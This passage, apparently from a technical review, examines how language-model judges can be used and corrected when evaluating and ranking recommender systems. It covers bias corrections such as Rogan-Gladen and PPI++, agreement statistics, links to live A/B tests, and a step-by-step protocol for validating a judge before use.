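Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena votes for each of three pairs of models. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. The usual interval from those 41 to 49 labels alone would be narrower, at about 24 to 26 points. With J between 0.14 and 0.46, the judges apparently added little.

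The method has done better on product search. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) extended it to the share of relevant products among the top four results. Adding verdicts from Claude 3 Sonnet to 30 human annotations reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about as much as 60% more annotations would have.

### How unequal error rates reverse a comparison

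Both methods can mislead a developer who applies one set of error rates to two recommenders. Suppose 50% of recommender A's items and 45% of recommender B's are plausible. The judge's sensitivity is 0.90 on both, but its specificity is 0.80 on A's items and 0.60 on B's, perhaps because B's implausible items are closer to plausible or have longer descriptions.

| | Recommender A | Recommender B |
|---|---|---|
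| True share | 50% | 45% |
| Raw yes share | 55% | 62.5% |
| Corrected with a specificity of 0.70 for both | 41.7% | 54.2% |
| Corrected with each recommender's own specificity | 50% | 45% |

The worse recommender leads by 7.5 points in the raw shares. Correcting both shares with the average specificity widens this false lead to 7.5 / 0.60 = 12.5 points, because the correction subtracts the same amount from both and divides both by the same J. As long as J is positive, a shared correction can't change which recommender leads, and it makes a false lead look larger.

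Using labels from only one recommender can be even worse. If B is the current system and the developer has labels only for its items, the correction gives the right share for B, 45%, but for A it gives (0.55 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.50, or 30%.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) expresses the error in a comparison of two recommenders as the difference between their biases. Each recommender's bias is the share of all its pairs that the judge wrongly accepts minus the share that it wrongly rejects, which is 10 − 5 = 5 points for A and 22 − 4.5 = 17.5 points for B. The comparison is therefore off by 12.5 points, which turns A's true lead of 5 points into a deficit of 7.5.

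Crayton studied how often six language models made unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists under follow-up prompts that applied different kinds of pressure. An automatic scorer had an F1 of 0.916 overall, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. With only 48 responses per prompt, chance could account for that range. A larger test on 300 matched cases gave clearer evidence that the scorer's errors varied with the prompt. One prompt increased unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by only 2.3 according to the reference labels. Another language model, Mistral Large 3, produced those labels, so the test measures disagreement between two automatic methods.

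Correcting each recommender's share of yes verdicts with its own error rates removes the bias but takes many labels. With 200 labels for each of A and B and unlimited verdicts, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 13 points with Rogan-Gladen and 8 with PPI++, both larger than the true lead of 5. PPI++ would need about 470 labels per recommender to reduce the margin to 5 points. Having the same users label both recommenders' items usually reduces the margin, because some of the variation between users cancels out.

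Lee and colleagues found that noise from the correction can outweigh its benefit. They ranked six chatbots by their estimated win rates in 100 random splits of the Chatbot Arena votes. With GPT-4.1 as judge and 10% of the votes as labels, the raw verdicts gave exactly the right order in 86% of splits and the corrected ones in only 46%. With 40% of the votes as labels, the corrected verdicts gave the right order in 75% of splits and the raw ones in 61%. The correction also helped with Gemini 3 Flash as judge. Its raw verdicts never gave the right order, but the corrected ones did in 37% of splits.

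### Fiedler's simulations and exam questions

Fiedler (2026) examined shared error rates most closely in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. In the simulations, system B was truly 5 points better than system A, and the judge's sensitivity equalled its specificity on each system. One series varied J for A's answers and kept J for B's answers 0.05 higher. The other fixed J at 0.30 for A's answers and raised it for B's.

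When J was 0.30 for both systems, the raw comparison was already biased, since it would show only 1.5 of the 5 points on average. The bias from sharing one Rogan-Gladen correction grew with the gap in J. Once the gap reached 0.30, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw comparison, and its intervals contained the truth less often. Even with a gap of 0.05, its intervals missed the truth too often at moderate values of J. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections removed much of the bias but left wide intervals. PPI++, with labels for each system, stayed close to 95% coverage throughout.

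Fiedler then used MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, to compare Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. A random third of the questions served as the labelled sample. For the shared correction, Fiedler treated Qwen as the existing system and used the error rates measured on Qwen's answers to correct the results for both models.

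The table gives Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals. PPI++ and the shared correction used the same total number of labels, while the separate Rogan-Gladen corrections used twice as many.

| Subject and method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Maths, true lead +0.3** | | |
| Raw verdicts | -4.6 (-7.8 to -1.6) | -3.8 (-7.0 to -0.7) |
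| Shared Rogan-Gladen | -8.9 (-15.6 to -3.0) | -5.7 (-10.6 to -1.0) |
| Separate Rogan-Gladen | -3.7 (-17.6 to 8.1) | -0.8 (-8.6 to 7.2) |
| PPI++ | -0.9 (-8.4 to 5.9) | -0.8 (-8.3 to 6.0) |
| **Biology, true lead +4.8** | | |
| Raw verdicts | -12.7 (-17.3 to -7.9) | -11.5 (-16.5 to -6.3) |
| Shared Rogan-Gladen | -33.0 (-49.3 to -19.4) | -21.8 (-34.1 to -11.7) |
| Separate Rogan-Gladen | -0.2 (-63.5 to 52.8) | -6.6 (-64.1 to 34.6) |
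| PPI++ | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was better than Qwen, but it scored well below Qwen on the raw verdicts and much further below after the shared correction, with intervals that excluded the true value by a wide margin. Most of the mismatch was in sensitivity, as Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Its J was 0.38 on Qwen and 0.09 on Gemma 3.

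PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead of Qwen but overstated its lead by about 9 or 10 points. Fiedler links this to the poor quality of the judges. The choice of which questions were labelled may matter more, because PPI++ relies mostly on the labels when the judges are weak, and its estimates were almost the same for both judges. Gemma 3 probably did unusually well, compared with Qwen, on the one-third of questions that happened to be labelled. Fiedler used a single split into labelled and unlabelled questions, so the results from the two judges are not independent.

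Fiedler also derives the error that results from correcting one system with another's rates:

error = [t × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − t) × (difference in specificity)] / J

Here t is the true share for the system being corrected, each difference is the judge's rate on that system minus the borrowed rate, and J is calculated from the borrowed rates. In maths, Mistral Large's sensitivity and specificity on Gemma 3 were each 0.06 lower than the borrowed rates. The formula gives an error of about -5.4 points, which accounts for most of the 7.3 points by which the shared correction underestimated Gemma 3's share.

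Fiedler proposes checking J on each system, and the gap between the two values, before using a shared correction. A large gap is a good reason not to share, but a small gap is only weak evidence that sharing is safe. In maths, the intervals for the gap included zero under both judges, yet the shared correction still wrongly put Qwen ahead.

The gap in J does not always reveal the problem. If a judge is more lenient towards one recommender, with sensitivity 0.10 higher and specificity 0.10 lower, J is the same for both. But the two differences add up in the formula, and with a J of 0.60 the error is 17 points.

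Fiedler's engineering questions come close to this case. Mistral Large had a specificity of 0.64 on Gemma 3 and 0.80 on Qwen, but its sensitivity was slightly higher on Gemma 3, so the interval for the difference in J included zero. The true lead was 1.2 points, but the shared correction put it at 20.8. Developers should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, as well as J.

Raw verdicts can also give the right comparison by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large overstated both models' accuracy by 39 points, but the errors cancelled, so the raw difference between the models was almost exactly right. Fiedler recommends reporting each system's error rates with intervals, stating whether the systems shared a correction, and making a weaker claim when the checks look bad, rather than choosing the method that gives the most favourable result.

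### A changed base rate and changed error rates

Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan-Gladen correction partly because it remains valid when the true share of yeses differs between the labelled sample and the pairs being scored. In their simulation, that share was 50% among the pairs being scored and between 25% and 75% in the labelled sample. Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased, while prediction-powered inference did not.

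For example, suppose the invented judge's labelled sample comes from last year's list, on which 60% of items were plausible and the judge approved 66%. On this year's list it approves 54%. If its error rates are unchanged, Rogan-Gladen correctly gives 40%. PPI gives 60 + (54 − 66) = 48%, and PPI++ gives about 54%. Both are too high because they assume that the labelled and unlabelled pairs come from the same population.

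This is consistent with Fiedler's results. Lee and colleagues let the proportion of plausible pairs change but assume that the judge assesses plausible and implausible pairs as accurately as before. Fiedler's judges treated correct answers from one model differently from correct answers from the other. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt could break their assumption in this way.

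PPI++ does not remove the need for new labels. Fiedler proves that when the labels come from another system, the PPI++ estimate is unbiased only if λ equals 1/J, even if the judge's error rates are the same on both systems. With that λ, PPI++ gives exactly the same estimate as Rogan-Gladen.

Reusing old error rates is most defensible when evaluating the same recommender a month later with the same judge, prompt and item descriptions. A new recommender may suggest different kinds of items and make different mistakes, so it needs its own labels.

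If the judge's errors depend on something the developer can observe, such as the length of a description or an item's popularity, Lee and colleagues suggest grouping items by that feature and measuring the error rates in each group. For example, the developer can correct the yes share separately for short and long descriptions, then average the two, weighted by how common each is in the new list. This accounts for a new recommender picking more items with long descriptions, but not for those items being harder to judge than the old recommender's long-description items.

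## Ranking recommenders by the judge's verdicts

To find the best of several recommenders, it is enough to know how they rank by share of plausible items, without knowing the true shares. A judge can get this ranking right even if it makes many mistakes on individual user-item pairs.

### From verdicts to a score

The simplest score is the share of yes verdicts among the first K items of each user's list, averaged over users. If the judge approves six of one user's ten items and eight of another's, the score is 0.70. This score ignores position, so a yes in tenth place counts as much as a yes in first place. NDCG gives more credit to early positions:

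DCG = sum over positions r = 1 to K of verdict / log₂(r + 1)

NDCG = DCG / DCG of an ideal list

A no adds nothing, and a yes adds 1 in first place, 0.5 in third and 0.29 in tenth. In a hold-out test, the ideal list starts with all the user's hidden choices. A judge has no such list because it sees only the items that the recommender proposed. Que and colleagues describe their ideal as the recommender's own list with the yes items moved to the top. The table applies this method to three invented lists of ten items.

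| Verdicts | Share of yes | NDCG, ideal made from the list's own yeses | NDCG, ideal of ten yeses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes, in first place | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| A no in first place, then nine yeses | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Ten yeses | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the ideal ranking is built only from the list's own approved items, a list with one approved item at the top gets a perfect score and beats a list with one rejected item followed by nine approved ones. The score then measures only whether the recommender put its approved items ahead of its rejected ones. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) describes a version that avoids this by assuming an unlimited supply of items with the top grade. For yes-or-no verdicts, that means dividing the list's DCG by the DCG of K yeses, as in the last column.

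Que and colleagues call one of their scores "Recall", but they divide the number of yeses by K, which makes it precision, the same as the share of yes. They could not compute recall because it requires the total number of items a user would like. They still define the true score as ordinary recall, which gives more weight to hits for users who like few items. Even a perfect judge might therefore not reproduce the true order of the recommenders.

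### Why errors on single pairs can cancel out

The earlier formula for the expected yes share can also be written as

yes share = (1 − specificity) + J × true share

If sensitivity and specificity are the same for every recommender and J is above 0, the expected yes share rises in a straight line with the true share. The recommender with the higher true share then has the higher expected yes share, even with a poor judge. A low J shrinks the gaps between expected yes shares, so the developer needs more verdicts to detect them. If the error rates differ between recommenders, the order can reverse, as in the earlier example of recommenders A and B.

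Research on search engines has many examples of judges that agree weakly with people on single items but strongly on rankings. *Judging the Judges* (2025, not the earlier paper of that title) describes a competition in which teams submitted language-model labels for search results. One team's labels had a kappa of only about 0.18 with the human labels but produced nearly the same ranking of search systems, with a tau above 0.9. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), the judge's labels had a weighted kappa of 0.52 to 0.82 with the reference labels, and the two sets of labels ranked 16 systems similarly, with a tau of 0.90 to 0.93.

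A search query states what the person wants, while a recommendation judge has to infer it, so these results may not carry over.

### GPT-5 and the MovieLens films

Penha and colleagues tested both kinds of agreement on films, using answers Smucker and Chamani had collected from 51 MovieLens users. The users had rated their interest in each film from 0 (not interested) to 4 (extremely interested), with 5 to 7 reserved for each person's top three. GPT-5 gave a score on the same 0-to-7 scale instead of a yes or no. For the tests on single films, it scored up to 50 films per user, and the researchers averaged three runs.

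They then paired every film that a user had some interest in with every film that the same user had no interest in, and checked which of the two GPT-5 scored higher. With all the film details in the prompt, GPT-5 put 56% of the pairs in the user's order, tied 26% and reversed 18%. If a tie counts as half correct, the ROC-AUC is 0.69, a little above the Spotify podcast judge's 0.64. Random guessing with the same share of ties would have ordered 37% of the pairs correctly.

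Longer histories and most film details helped, although the full set of details did no better than the title and language alone. Two films were harder to order when the user was similarly interested in both. Correct orderings rose to 69% when GPT-5 scored eleven criteria, such as mood, pacing and cast, and the scores were added up. Reversals also rose, to 27%, because the sums rarely tied. With ties counted as half correct, the gain was only about two percentage points.

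For the system-level test, Penha and colleagues trained 14 recommenders and ranked them twice, once by the users' answers and once by GPT-5's scores. They scored each list by how closely it matched an ideal ranking, with more weight on the top items. Tau measures how well the two rankings of recommenders agree. It is the number of recommender pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Fourteen recommenders make 91 pairs, but the published tau values fit a total of 90, probably because two nearly identical recommenders tied.

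| Films scored by GPT-5 per user | Tau with the ranking from users' answers | Recommender pairs reversed, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 20 |
| 50 | 0.73 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 6 |
| 200 | 0.84 | 7 |

A hold-out test on old ratings reached a tau of only 0.33. Penha and colleagues cite 0.90 as a common standard for two rankings based on separate sets of human labels, so the judge's 0.87 is close to what a second group of people might achieve. A version of tau that usually gives more weight to the top of the ranking was 0.94. The small drop from 100 to 200 films comes from one pair of recommenders switching order.

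However, some of this agreement may not come from GPT-5's judgment. Both rankings counted every unlabelled film as a bad recommendation, and GPT-5 scored only films that the users had also assessed. The share of a recommender's top 100 films that users had assessed ranged from 7% to 84%. A recommender with few assessed films would score badly under both sets of labels, whatever scores GPT-5 gave those films. Scoring more films per user also left fewer films unlabelled, which could account for part of the rise in tau. Recalculating tau with random scores for the same films would be a useful control, but the paper doesn't report one. The 0.87 is therefore good evidence that GPT-5's scores can replace most of the users' answers in this collection, but weaker evidence for using a judge to label every item in every list.

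### Choosing a podcast recommender at Spotify

Penha and colleagues also used a judge during four months of work on a podcast recommender. It scored the top five recommendations for each of 100 users on topic, hosts and guests, style and tone, and then overall. The judge's ranking of the candidate models agreed poorly with the ranking from logged behaviour. As described earlier, the judge and 20 employees both preferred the model that corrected for popularity.

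The published employee preferences of 52.4% to 28.6% would fit 11 choices against 6, with 4 ties. If the two models were equally good, a margin at least that large would occur by chance about one time in three. The case shows that a judge can change which model a company picks, but it provides little evidence that the new pick is better.

### Videos and coats

Que and colleagues tested a yes-or-no judge on two collections, KuaiRec and Coat, using the reject-by-default prompt described at the start. For KuaiRec, the judge read the captions, tags and categories of up to 50 videos from a user's history. Coat contains 290 users and 300 coats and jackets. Each user had rated 16 randomly chosen items, so the old recommender's choices did not distort the test. A rating above 3 out of 5 counted as a like. The judge saw only each item's gender, type and colour, and a history of 14 to 16 other items.

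The table gives tau with the true ranking for the judge (Qwen3-30B-A3B) and for an ordinary hold-out test. The paper calls the share of yes verdicts "Recall".

| Collection and list length | Judge, share of yes | Hold-out test, recall | Judge, NDCG | Hold-out test, NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec, 20 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| KuaiRec, 50 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| KuaiRec, 100 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
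| Coat, 3 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.64 | -0.57 |
| Coat, 5 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.57 | -0.29 |
| Coat, 10 | 0.21 | -0.07 | 0.71 | -0.36 |

The judge did better in all twelve comparisons, but these reuse the same recommenders and many of the same verdicts, so they are far from independent. Although the paper names nine recommenders, its tau values fit eight, which form 28 pairs. A tau of 0.71 means the judge ordered 24 of those pairs correctly, and 0.29 means 18. A random ranking of eight recommenders would reach 0.71 less than 1% of the time. For lists of ten coats, the judge's tau was 0.21, which a random ranking would reach about 27% of the time, so the judge may have done no better than chance there.

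The researchers also changed the prompt and shortened the histories, using lists of five coats.

| Change to the judge | Tau, share of yes | Tau, NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Prompt reworded | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| No rule to reject by default | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| No rule to reason before scoring | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 60% of the history | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 30% of the history | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 10% of the history | 0.37 | -0.21 |

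Que and colleagues conclude that the judge tolerates short histories as long as 30% of the items remain. The share of yes verdicts is consistent with this, but tau for NDCG had already halved with 60% remaining. Removing most of a user's history is also unlikely to improve the judge, although the first column suggests it does. Just four recommender pairs account for a fall from 0.57 to 0.29, so much of this table may be noise. The clearest failure is at 10%, where the history contained only one or two coats.

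Dropping the reject-by-default rule raised one tau and lowered the other. The definition of NDCG may explain this. A more lenient judge approves more of each list, and if the ideal ranking is computed from the list's own yeses, a list with nearly all yeses scores close to 1 regardless of their positions. The recommenders' scores are then so close that small errors decide their order.

### Near-equal recommenders and small sets

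Swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes tau by 2 divided by the number of recommender pairs. The change is 0.13 with six recommenders, 0.07 with eight and 0.02 with fourteen. A difference of 0.1 between two judges' taus may therefore be meaningless in a study with few recommenders.

The choice of recommenders matters as much as their number. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that adding systems of very different quality can inflate tau even if the judge can't separate the best ones. Each easy comparison, such as a good recommender against one that picks at random, adds a correctly ordered pair to the total. Developers usually compare versions that are much closer in quality.

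The invented judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. If 40% of one recommender's items and 50% of another's are plausible, the expected yes shares are 54% and 60%. With 1,000 independent verdicts on each, the better recommender gets the higher yes share more than 99% of the time. If the plausible shares are instead 40% and 42%, the expected yes shares are 54% and 55.2%, and the better recommender gets the higher yes share only about 70% of the time with 1,000 verdicts each. With 10,000 each, that rises to about 95%.

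That calculation assumes equal error rates. If the judge's specificity is 0.73 instead of 0.70 on the better recommender's items, that recommender's expected yes share drops to 53.5%, below the other's. Collecting more verdicts then makes the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. The same three-point difference in specificity would not have reversed the comparison between 40% and 50%.

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) found this kind of error in current models. Five judges compared pairs of answers from nine chatbots, drawn from 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes, with each pair shown in both orders.

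| Judge | Kappa with the votes | Tau with the voters' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

All five judges agreed poorly with individual votes, partly because one person's vote is a noisy label, but their rankings varied from nearly right to nearly useless. GPT-6 Luna favoured Anthropic's chatbots much more than voters did, while Haiku favoured them less. Among 23 pairs of chatbots with a clear winner among voters, Haiku and Flash-Lite each needed only 25 verdicts to find the winner reliably in 22. Luna failed to find the winner reliably in 16 of the pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts. It ran with reasoning switched off, which may have contributed.

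Requiring a second judge to agree removed most of Luna's wrong conclusions, but it left a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite, which come from different companies, made the same single mistake, so comparing them could not reveal it. These judges compared two answers to a written request, but a recommendation judge that favours one recommender's style of item would cause the same problem.

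Studies that rank a small set of recommenders can also disagree about the right order. In *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs*, Bonin, Heuillet and Durand (2025) had language models compare whole lists of songs or news articles from six recommenders. They checked the ranking against a weighted mix of accuracy, novelty, diversity and serendipity, all calculated from existing records. Tau was between 0 and 0.40 depending on the weights, and no value was distinguishable from chance. Two statistical corrections of logged data did much better when the mix favoured accuracy, but gave negative taus when it favoured diversity. Bonin and colleagues propose using the judge as a filter before live tests, not as a substitute for them.

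### Predicting live tests

The four A/B tests at Snap provide the most direct evidence from a recommender. Zhang and colleagues compared each new version with its predecessor, first by the share of products the judge marked relevant and then on live traffic. The first column below converts their logarithmic figures to percentages.

| New version | Share of relevant products | Click-through rate | Conversion rate |
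|---|---|---|---|
| Content-based, first | +37% | +0.15% | +1.47% |
| Content-based, second | +50% | +0.21% | +4.98% |
| Engagement-based, first | +17% | +0.35% | +2.60% |
| Engagement-based, second | +15% | +0.21% | +2.19% |

Every version that the judge scored higher also did better with users, but the sizes of the gains did not match. The version with the largest gain in clicks had one of the smallest gains in the judge's scores. A bigger problem is that all four tests were successes, so a program that always predicted an improvement would have been right every time too. Testing whether the judge can detect a bad change would require live tests of some versions that it scores lower. Amazon's single A/B test, which also matched its judge's verdict, has the same limitation.

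Zhang and colleagues also used the judge to score six methods of finding products for a user, and compared the scores with the share of those products that the user went on to buy. The correlation was 0.97 when the score was the share of products the judge labeled relevant, but only 0.55 when it was NDCG calculated from the same labels. The 0.97 depends heavily on two methods that were far ahead in both relevance and purchases, one of which simply shows people products they have already looked at. Among the other four, the published values give a correlation of about 0.13. The judge could evidently separate very good methods from ordinary ones, but these figures don't show that it could rank the ordinary ones.

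More live tests exist for a different technique, in which a language model plays the user. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) built simulated users that browse, click and leave, each with a daily schedule, a mood and a budget. They replayed 55 past A/B tests from a food recommendation platform, and their simulator's predictions of the number of pages visited correlated with the real results more strongly than those of earlier simulators. They also used the simulator to choose a recommender's settings. Once deployed, those settings gave an average viewing ratio of 0.589, against 0.535 for settings chosen by NDCG and 0.521 for the original ones. These results are encouraging for simulation but may not apply to a yes-or-no judge, which does not model when people browse or why they stop.

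In the largest test outside recommendation, *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash looked at screenshots of two versions of a web page and predicted which had won a real A/B test. Its predictions agreed poorly with the outcomes, with a kappa of 0.14 over 330 tests, and a more expensive model did no better. On the 150 tests with a statistically significant winner, kappa was 0.11, which could be due to chance. Always picking the new version would have been right about three times in four, because the collection contained mostly successful changes. Dooskin's company sells such predictions, which makes the poor result more credible. A recommendation judge has more to work with, since a web page test involves no user history, but the result shows that a plausible opinion about a design can be a poor predictor of what people do.

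*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), which describes work at Netflix, calls a judge's agreement with people necessary but not sufficient for users to benefit. Netflix therefore compared judge-approved explanations with no explanations in a five-week A/B test on tens of millions of members. Viewing of titles new to the member rose by 0.2%, and sessions in which the member found something to play rose by 0.3%. Effects this small would be hard to infer from the share of yes verdicts.

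Pinterest uses a judge during live tests as well as before them. According to *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest*, the company samples matching search queries from both groups in an A/B test and has a language model grade the top 25 results for each query. Matching the queries removes differences caused by what people searched for. The grades then show whether the version users respond to better also gives more relevant results.

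## Testing a judge and setting its cut-off before use

A hypothetical film service wants to know whether a new recommender picks better films than its current one. It plans to use a language-model judge for this comparison and, if the judge proves good enough, for later versions too. The service should test the judge before looking at either recommender's score, because its developers can easily convince themselves to trust a judge that favours the recommender they have just built.

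### From a claim to a label

The developer first writes down the claim that the score has to support, which is that the new recommender's lists of ten contain more films that users are interested in watching. To get reference labels that match this claim, the developer asks users to read each film's description and say whether they are interested in watching it. A claim that people will watch more films would need viewing records instead.

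The developer also decides in advance what counts as a yes. If users answer on a scale from 1 to 5, a 3 could count as either a yes or a no. Guerdan and colleagues describe a similar cut-off, the share of raters who must say yes, as a policy decision.

A judge can filter items or estimate the share of recommendations that fit. Each wrong verdict does harm when the judge filters, but wrong yeses and wrong noes can offset each other when it estimates a share. The film service needs an estimated share now and hopes to use the judge later to remove poor films from lists before users see them.

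### How many pairs to label

The number of labels depends on how precisely the developer needs to know each error rate. For a 95% margin of error,

pairs needed = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) / margin²

To estimate a specificity near 0.70 to within 0.05, the developer needs 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025, or about 323 pairs. All of them must be implausible, because specificity is measured only on implausible pairs. If only 10% of the recommended films are implausible, the developer would need to check about 3,230 random pairs to find 323.

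A margin of 0.05 is not especially tight. If 60% of films are plausible and the judge's J is 0.60, an error of 0.05 in specificity moves the corrected share by about 3.3 points. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. A typical recommender needs more labels for the same width, because the corrected share in that example is 0% and the formula cuts off the part of the interval below zero.

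In the film service's small pilot, users reject 40% of the films, so getting 323 implausible pairs requires about 808 pairs in total. The developer raises this number because each user rates ten films, and one misleading history can cause several wrong verdicts. With four implausible films per user and a correlation of 0.1 between the judge's errors on them, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3. The target for each recommender becomes 420 implausible pairs, which requires 1,050 pairs from 105 users.

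The same users rate films from both recommenders, in random order and without knowing which recommender chose which film. *RAGEAR* (Granata, Lamazzi and colleagues, 2026) used a small design of this kind for university courses. Two people assessed each of the 60 lists that three recommenders produced for 20 student queries, without being told which recommender had produced it. The judge, GPT-4.1 nano, was then run on all 152 queries. The judge and the raters picked out the same relevant courses every time, which suggests that the cases were easy.

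The film service could decide this one comparison from its 2,100 answers, without a judge. Collecting them to test the judge is worthwhile only if the judge will also score many later versions, with a smaller check on each.

Labeling a larger share of the films the judge rejected than of those it approved finds more implausible films for the same number of labels, but it inflates the judge's measured specificity unless the developer weights the results. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 recommended films are implausible. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 rejects 1,600 films, of which 700 are implausible. If the developer labels 400 rejected and 400 approved films, about 175 of the rejected ones and 14 of the approved ones will be implausible. The measured specificity is then 175 / 189, or 0.93, because the sample includes a quarter of the rejected films but only one in 21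 of the approved ones. Counting each rejected film 4 times and each approved film 21 times brings the estimate back to about 0.70, but this estimate depends heavily on the 14 implausible films among the approved ones.

A developer who can't survey users yet can first test the judge on public data. According to Que and colleagues, KuaiRec and Coat are the only real-world collections with both unbiased test data and item text. KuaiRec covers short videos and Coat covers coats, so testing on them can reveal a broken prompt but not the judge's error rates for films.

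### An untouched final set

The developer needs a *development set* for adjusting the prompt and a *final set* for measuring the finished judge. The film service asks 20 more users to rate ten films from each recommender, which gives 400 pairs for the development set. No user appears in both sets, because the developer could otherwise tune the prompt to the tastes of someone in the final set.

Reusing the development set for the final estimate would make the judge look better than it is. Suppose the developer tries 20 prompts that all have a true specificity of 0.70. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best prompt would appear to reach about 0.77 by luck on the 160 implausible development pairs. The effect is smaller in practice because prompts tend to fail on the same pairs, but it always biases the selected prompt's score upward.

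Before running the judge on the final set, the developer fixes the model version, prompt, settings, item format and cut-off. If the developer then changes the prompt because the results are disappointing, the final set has become a second development set, and the developer needs freshly labelled items to test the new judge.

### Control tests

The developer can find out which parts of the input affect the judge's answers by changing one part at a time in the development set. Error rates don't show this, even when they are good.

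| Change | What a sound judge does | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Another user's history | Loses most of its agreement with the original user | It rates films, not their fit with a person |
| No history | Gives every user the same verdict on a film, usually a no | It approves films on fame or general appeal |
| A random film | Almost always says no | It approves nearly anything |
| A near miss: right genre, known dislike | Usually says no | It matches genres and ignores dislikes |
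| The same prompt in different words | Changes few verdicts, in both directions | The wording sets the cut-off |
| The same prompt again | Changes almost none | Single verdicts are partly random |

A film that suits one user may suit another, so a judge that uses the history can still give the same answer after the history is swapped. The developer can recalculate J with the swapped history, still using the original user's answers as labels. If J falls from 0.60 to 0.10, the remaining 0.10 comes from knowledge that applies to everyone, such as which films most people enjoy. If J falls only to 0.50, the judge hardly uses the history.

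A judge can pass this test by matching genres alone. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the usual drop comes from a change of topic. They trained a small system built on Qwen2.5-3B to sort news articles into 15 categories, given six articles from the user's history. They then swapped the history without changing the trained system.

| History supplied | Accuracy |
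|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, matched by category and content | 78.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

Replacing a user's history with a random user's lowered the score by 10.1 points, but using a similar user's history lowered it by only 3.6, and using the matched articles by 0.9. For users who were not in the training data, their own history scored 0.65 points higher than a similar user's, a difference that could be due to chance. A version trained without any history scored 77.1%, so the true benefit of the history was 2.3 points, not the 4.8 suggested by removing it from the system trained with it.

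In a small pilot on choosing tags for films, accuracy was 50.0% with the user's own history, 50.1% with a similar user's, 49.6% with a random user's and 45.1% with none. Almost any history helped, perhaps because it showed the system what the task looked like. These systems sorted items rather than judging recommendations, but a judge's accuracy could also improve with a history even if the judge ignores the user's particular tastes. To check for this, a film service should replace the user's history with that of someone who watches the same genres, and separately with a random user's. The Amazon judge that usually recognised a customer's own list was not tested against similar customers.

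*Less Is Personal* (2026) describes a finer control that replaces a single record with another user's record of similar content. Romanova and colleagues found that replacing one or two of the six articles changed accuracy by at most half a point, so this control needs many pairs.

For the last two rows of the control table, the developer runs the identical prompt twice to learn how many verdicts change by chance, then compares that number with how many change when the prompt is reworded. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each answer and no text. JEV changed none of its decisions in 96 repeated requests but changed 4 of 48 when the instructions were reworded, so getting the same verdict every time doesn't show that it would survive a change of wording.

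### Why random films flatter a judge

Random films are convenient negative examples because using them requires no survey. Almost all are a poor fit for any given user, and many are obviously so. A recommender's mistakes are less obvious, because it chose each film for some resemblance to the user's history.

Suppose the judge rejects 98% of random films but only 63% of near misses, and 80% of the recommender's bad suggestions are near misses. Its specificity on the recommender's actual mistakes is 0.80 × 0.63 + 0.20 × 0.98 = 0.70, and its J is 0.60. A test with random films would give a specificity of 0.98 and a J of 0.88. A developer who used the random-film figures to correct a yes share of 66% would estimate that 73% of the films are plausible, when the true share is 60%.

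*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) reports a test of four language-model judges on hard cases from a tool that writes personalised research reports. For each output that a user disliked, the researchers took two that the same user liked, one chosen at random and one as close as possible in style to the disliked output. They gave the judges the same context as the users and six examples, then asked which outputs the user would like. None of the judges did better than a program that always gave the most common answer.

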